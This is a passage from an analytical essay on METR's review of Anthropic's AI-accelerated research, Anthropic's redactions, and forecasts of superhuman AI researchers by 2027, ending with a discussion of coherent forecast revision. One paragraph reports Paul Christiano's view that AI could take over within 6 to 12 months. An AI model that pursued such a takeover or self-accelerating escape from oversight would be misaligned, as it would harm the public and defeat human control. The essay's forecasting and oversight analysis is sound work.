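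The investigators saw data on each stage of training, benchmark results for unreleased models, and Anthropic's projections for future ones. On their main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic's scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Given this and the other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

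Unreleased models were important to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Zvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but that the internal models rule out this reading.

Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their recorded scores, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

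METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably contributed a lot to the acceleration in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. This caution is reasonable, since progress can speed up without AI doing the research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's comparison period already includes the first of those models, so their arrival can't explain the later increase, though further gains from the same kind of training might.

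Employees' own estimates were much higher. They reported a roughly 12-fold gain with the most capable internal model, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If 12 were the true coding uplift, Kokotajlo's August model would put AC only four months away. But METR heard that AI was mainly assisting researchers and contributed little entirely on its own, which is hard to reconcile with AC being so close. The self-reports are therefore probably too high, or they describe gains on tasks that don't limit the company's progress.

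uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German republication of METR's summary, includes METR's account of how it could be wrong. The index favours tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, so the acceleration could be smaller than it looks. It could also be larger, because some growth rates had risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated AI's growing effect on the real world.

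### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its general conclusions freely and listed what it couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement far more than they should on such an important question. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about it.

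Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to verify. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the selective release of data especially frustrated critics who had questioned whether METR could act as a check on Anthropic while relying on its cooperation.

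Outside access was still useful, as a comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report shows. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. The difference between the versions matters because a factor of 2 was Anthropic's warning threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed that threshold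 already.

### From METR's estimate to 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts. They estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. If METR's guess of 80% applies to the logarithm of the speed-up, it implies about the same speed-up, since $2^{0.8}$ is 1.74. The low and high ends of METR's range give 1.2 and 2.4.

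They then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways.

| Method | What it extends | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Growth in self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing research speed-up from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
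| Tom Davidson's simple model | A software feedback loop that sustains itself | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The simple methods support a date in late 2027 or the first half of 2028. Most of them ignore any further acceleration from automation, which may make their dates too late. The labour method may give too early a date if employees exaggerate their gains. Davidson's model applies only if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion, so it isn't evidence that they will. The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than the table suggests, because most of them extend recent trends that come largely from one company.

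The filtered model gives the earliest date, only three months after the update. In its median run, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. When the authors also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, the forecast moved noticeably later, because growth from 1.2-fold to 1.7-fold by November is slower than in most runs that matched only the November figure.

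Filtering on exactly 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as known. Suppose a forecaster had thought it 5% likely that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold and 95% likely that the factor was about 1.2. If METR's findings were ten times as likely in the first case, the forecaster should raise the probability of that case to 34%, which would still leave a factor of about 1.2 more likely.

The authors concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, which implies only that they put the chance above 50%. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the author. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his median moved about a year earlier. Lifland's forecast changed much more, since his median for AC, an easier milestone, had been January 2030.

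The authors published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They had some possible explanations for why their model had been wrong but could not decide between them. This is a significant weakness, because an obstacle the model omits could matter more than whatever made its predictions of progress too slow.

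### Other forecasters and critics

Zvi put the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028 even though nobody had slowed AI down. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default, and he advised against any plan that would fail if it arrived later.

Zvi's main complaint was that the revisions came too late. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their faster progress, and six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had included an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5-fold. Zvi made only minor changes to his own view. He noted that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate is far above those figures, though the low end of its range is not far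 above them.

Ramez Naam, by contrast, used data on work inside OpenAI and found that the length of real research task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks with answers that a computer can check. His result doesn't contradict METR's main finding, which was about well-specified tasks at a different company, and he used little data from Anthropic because it had released less. But it is a good objection to drawing conclusions about SAR from METR's finding, because much of AI research is poorly specified, and an AI that improves twice as fast at tidy tasks may not do so at the rest.

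Some people reacted with more alarm than the AI Futures Project. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, predicted very rapid progress and thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. That phrase doesn't imply that he considered such a disaster more likely than not, and the magazine describes the view that the government could be overthrown that soon as an outlier even among people who work on AI safety.

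Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she also asked for far more and far better evidence. A sceptic of the intelligence explosion thought the report left out too much to be convincing and also wanted more data, but expected it to show something very different.

Anthropic's response was closer to METR's position than to the new forecasts. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. He noted METR's view that development could speed up further, and its finding that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. An AI that met the definition of SAR could make those contributions, so the time until SAR depends on how soon AI becomes able to make them. A measurement of the present pace doesn't show that.

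### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters settled on this condition in August because they thought forecasting how fast AI *could* advance was more informative than guessing how governments and companies would act. They can also estimate how much a policy restricting computing power would delay each milestone by simulating training runs.

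By November the condition mattered much more. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had called on the industry in September to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Lifland and colleagues wanted an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would make their own condition false.

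Suppose SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is then 48%. SAR is "likely in 2027" in a forecast that assumes no slowdown and slightly unlikely in one that includes the chance of a slowdown, even though both forecasts reflect the same view of the technology.

A short pause is harder to classify. If the leading company stops training its best models for a month, the delay could be a month, less if a rival continues and takes the lead, or more if the company adopts slower methods afterwards. The authors would probably not call one month a substantial slowdown, and it would hardly affect a forecast with a median in 2034. But a month is a third of the wait implied by their filtered model. As the expected date gets closer, ordinary decisions about when to train a model start to matter as much as the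 uncertainties that forecasters model.

Companies and governments are more likely to intervene to slow AI when it advances quickly or causes serious incidents. A slowdown would therefore most often rule out the earliest dates, so a forecast of what will actually happen should differ from the conditional forecast mainly by giving those dates less probability.

### When a large revision is a mistake

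A coherent forecaster's probability for a fixed event, such as SAR arriving before 2028, must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. This rule doesn't apply to a median date, which should tend to move later as time passes without the milestone.

The rule also limits how often a probability can rise far. If someone starts at $p$, the chance that they ever reach a higher probability $q$ is at most $p/q$, because otherwise their average later probability would be above $p$.

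In March, Kokotajlo gave TED-AI a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029, so he gave at most 28% to its arrival before 2028. If he was the author who gave 65% in November, a coherent forecaster would make a rise that large at most 43% of the time, which is unremarkable. Lifland's change is more surprising. In August, his 10th percentile for AC was June 2027, and TED-AI is much harder, so his probability of TED-AI before 2028 was probably about 10% or less. In November, every author gave it at least 35%. A coherent forecaster would go from 10% to 35% at most 29% of the time, and the limit is lower if Lifland started below 10% or ended above 35%. Good forecasters sometimes make unlikely revisions, so a single one is weak evidence against a forecaster.

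A longer record can show whether someone overreacts. For a coherent forecaster, each revision gives no clue to the direction of the next. If the forecaster starts at $p$ and keeps revising until the answer is known, the squares of the revisions should therefore add up, on average, to

$$p(1-p)$$

This is 0.16 for someone who starts at 20%. Moving from 20% to 50%, back to 20% and up to 50% again adds up to 0.27 before the question is resolved. One such sequence could be bad luck, but a forecaster who did this on many questions would be giving too much weight to the latest news. Forecasts whose dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026 may reflect the same overreaction, but we can't tell from the published record because it consists mostly of medians.

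When a forecaster underreacts to new evidence, each revision tends to be followed by another in the same direction. All of Lifland's recorded revisions between 2021 and April 2025 moved his median earlier, even though the passage of time alone should have moved it later. This suggests that he was giving new evidence too little weight, but it is not conclusive because one surprise, the success of language models, affected the whole period. The three revisions of 2026 also went in one direction, but this would happen a quarter of the time if earlier and later were equally likely at each revision.

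Zvi's complaint is, in effect, that forecasters underreacted. It is strongest for information that was public before METR's report, such as Anthropic's estimate for Opus 5.5. Forecasters who expected METR to confirm that estimate should have moved their dates in September. Those who doubted a company's claims about itself had good reason to wait for outside investigators, and to revise a lot once the investigators largely agreed.

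Sometimes a forecaster needs to make a large revision because the old model has failed. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% probability to a model under which a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was 4% likely, and 10% to a second model under which it was 40% likely. If the speed-up is real, the forecaster should raise the second model's probability to 53%. Someone who only selects the original model's runs that match the speed-up never gives the second model more weight, and their forecast will be too narrow if the second model implies very different dates.

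McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast its AI was progressing. A forecaster who already expected the analysis to show a further acceleration should have factored that acceleration into their November forecast, and should have moved their predicted dates later if the analysis showed anything less.
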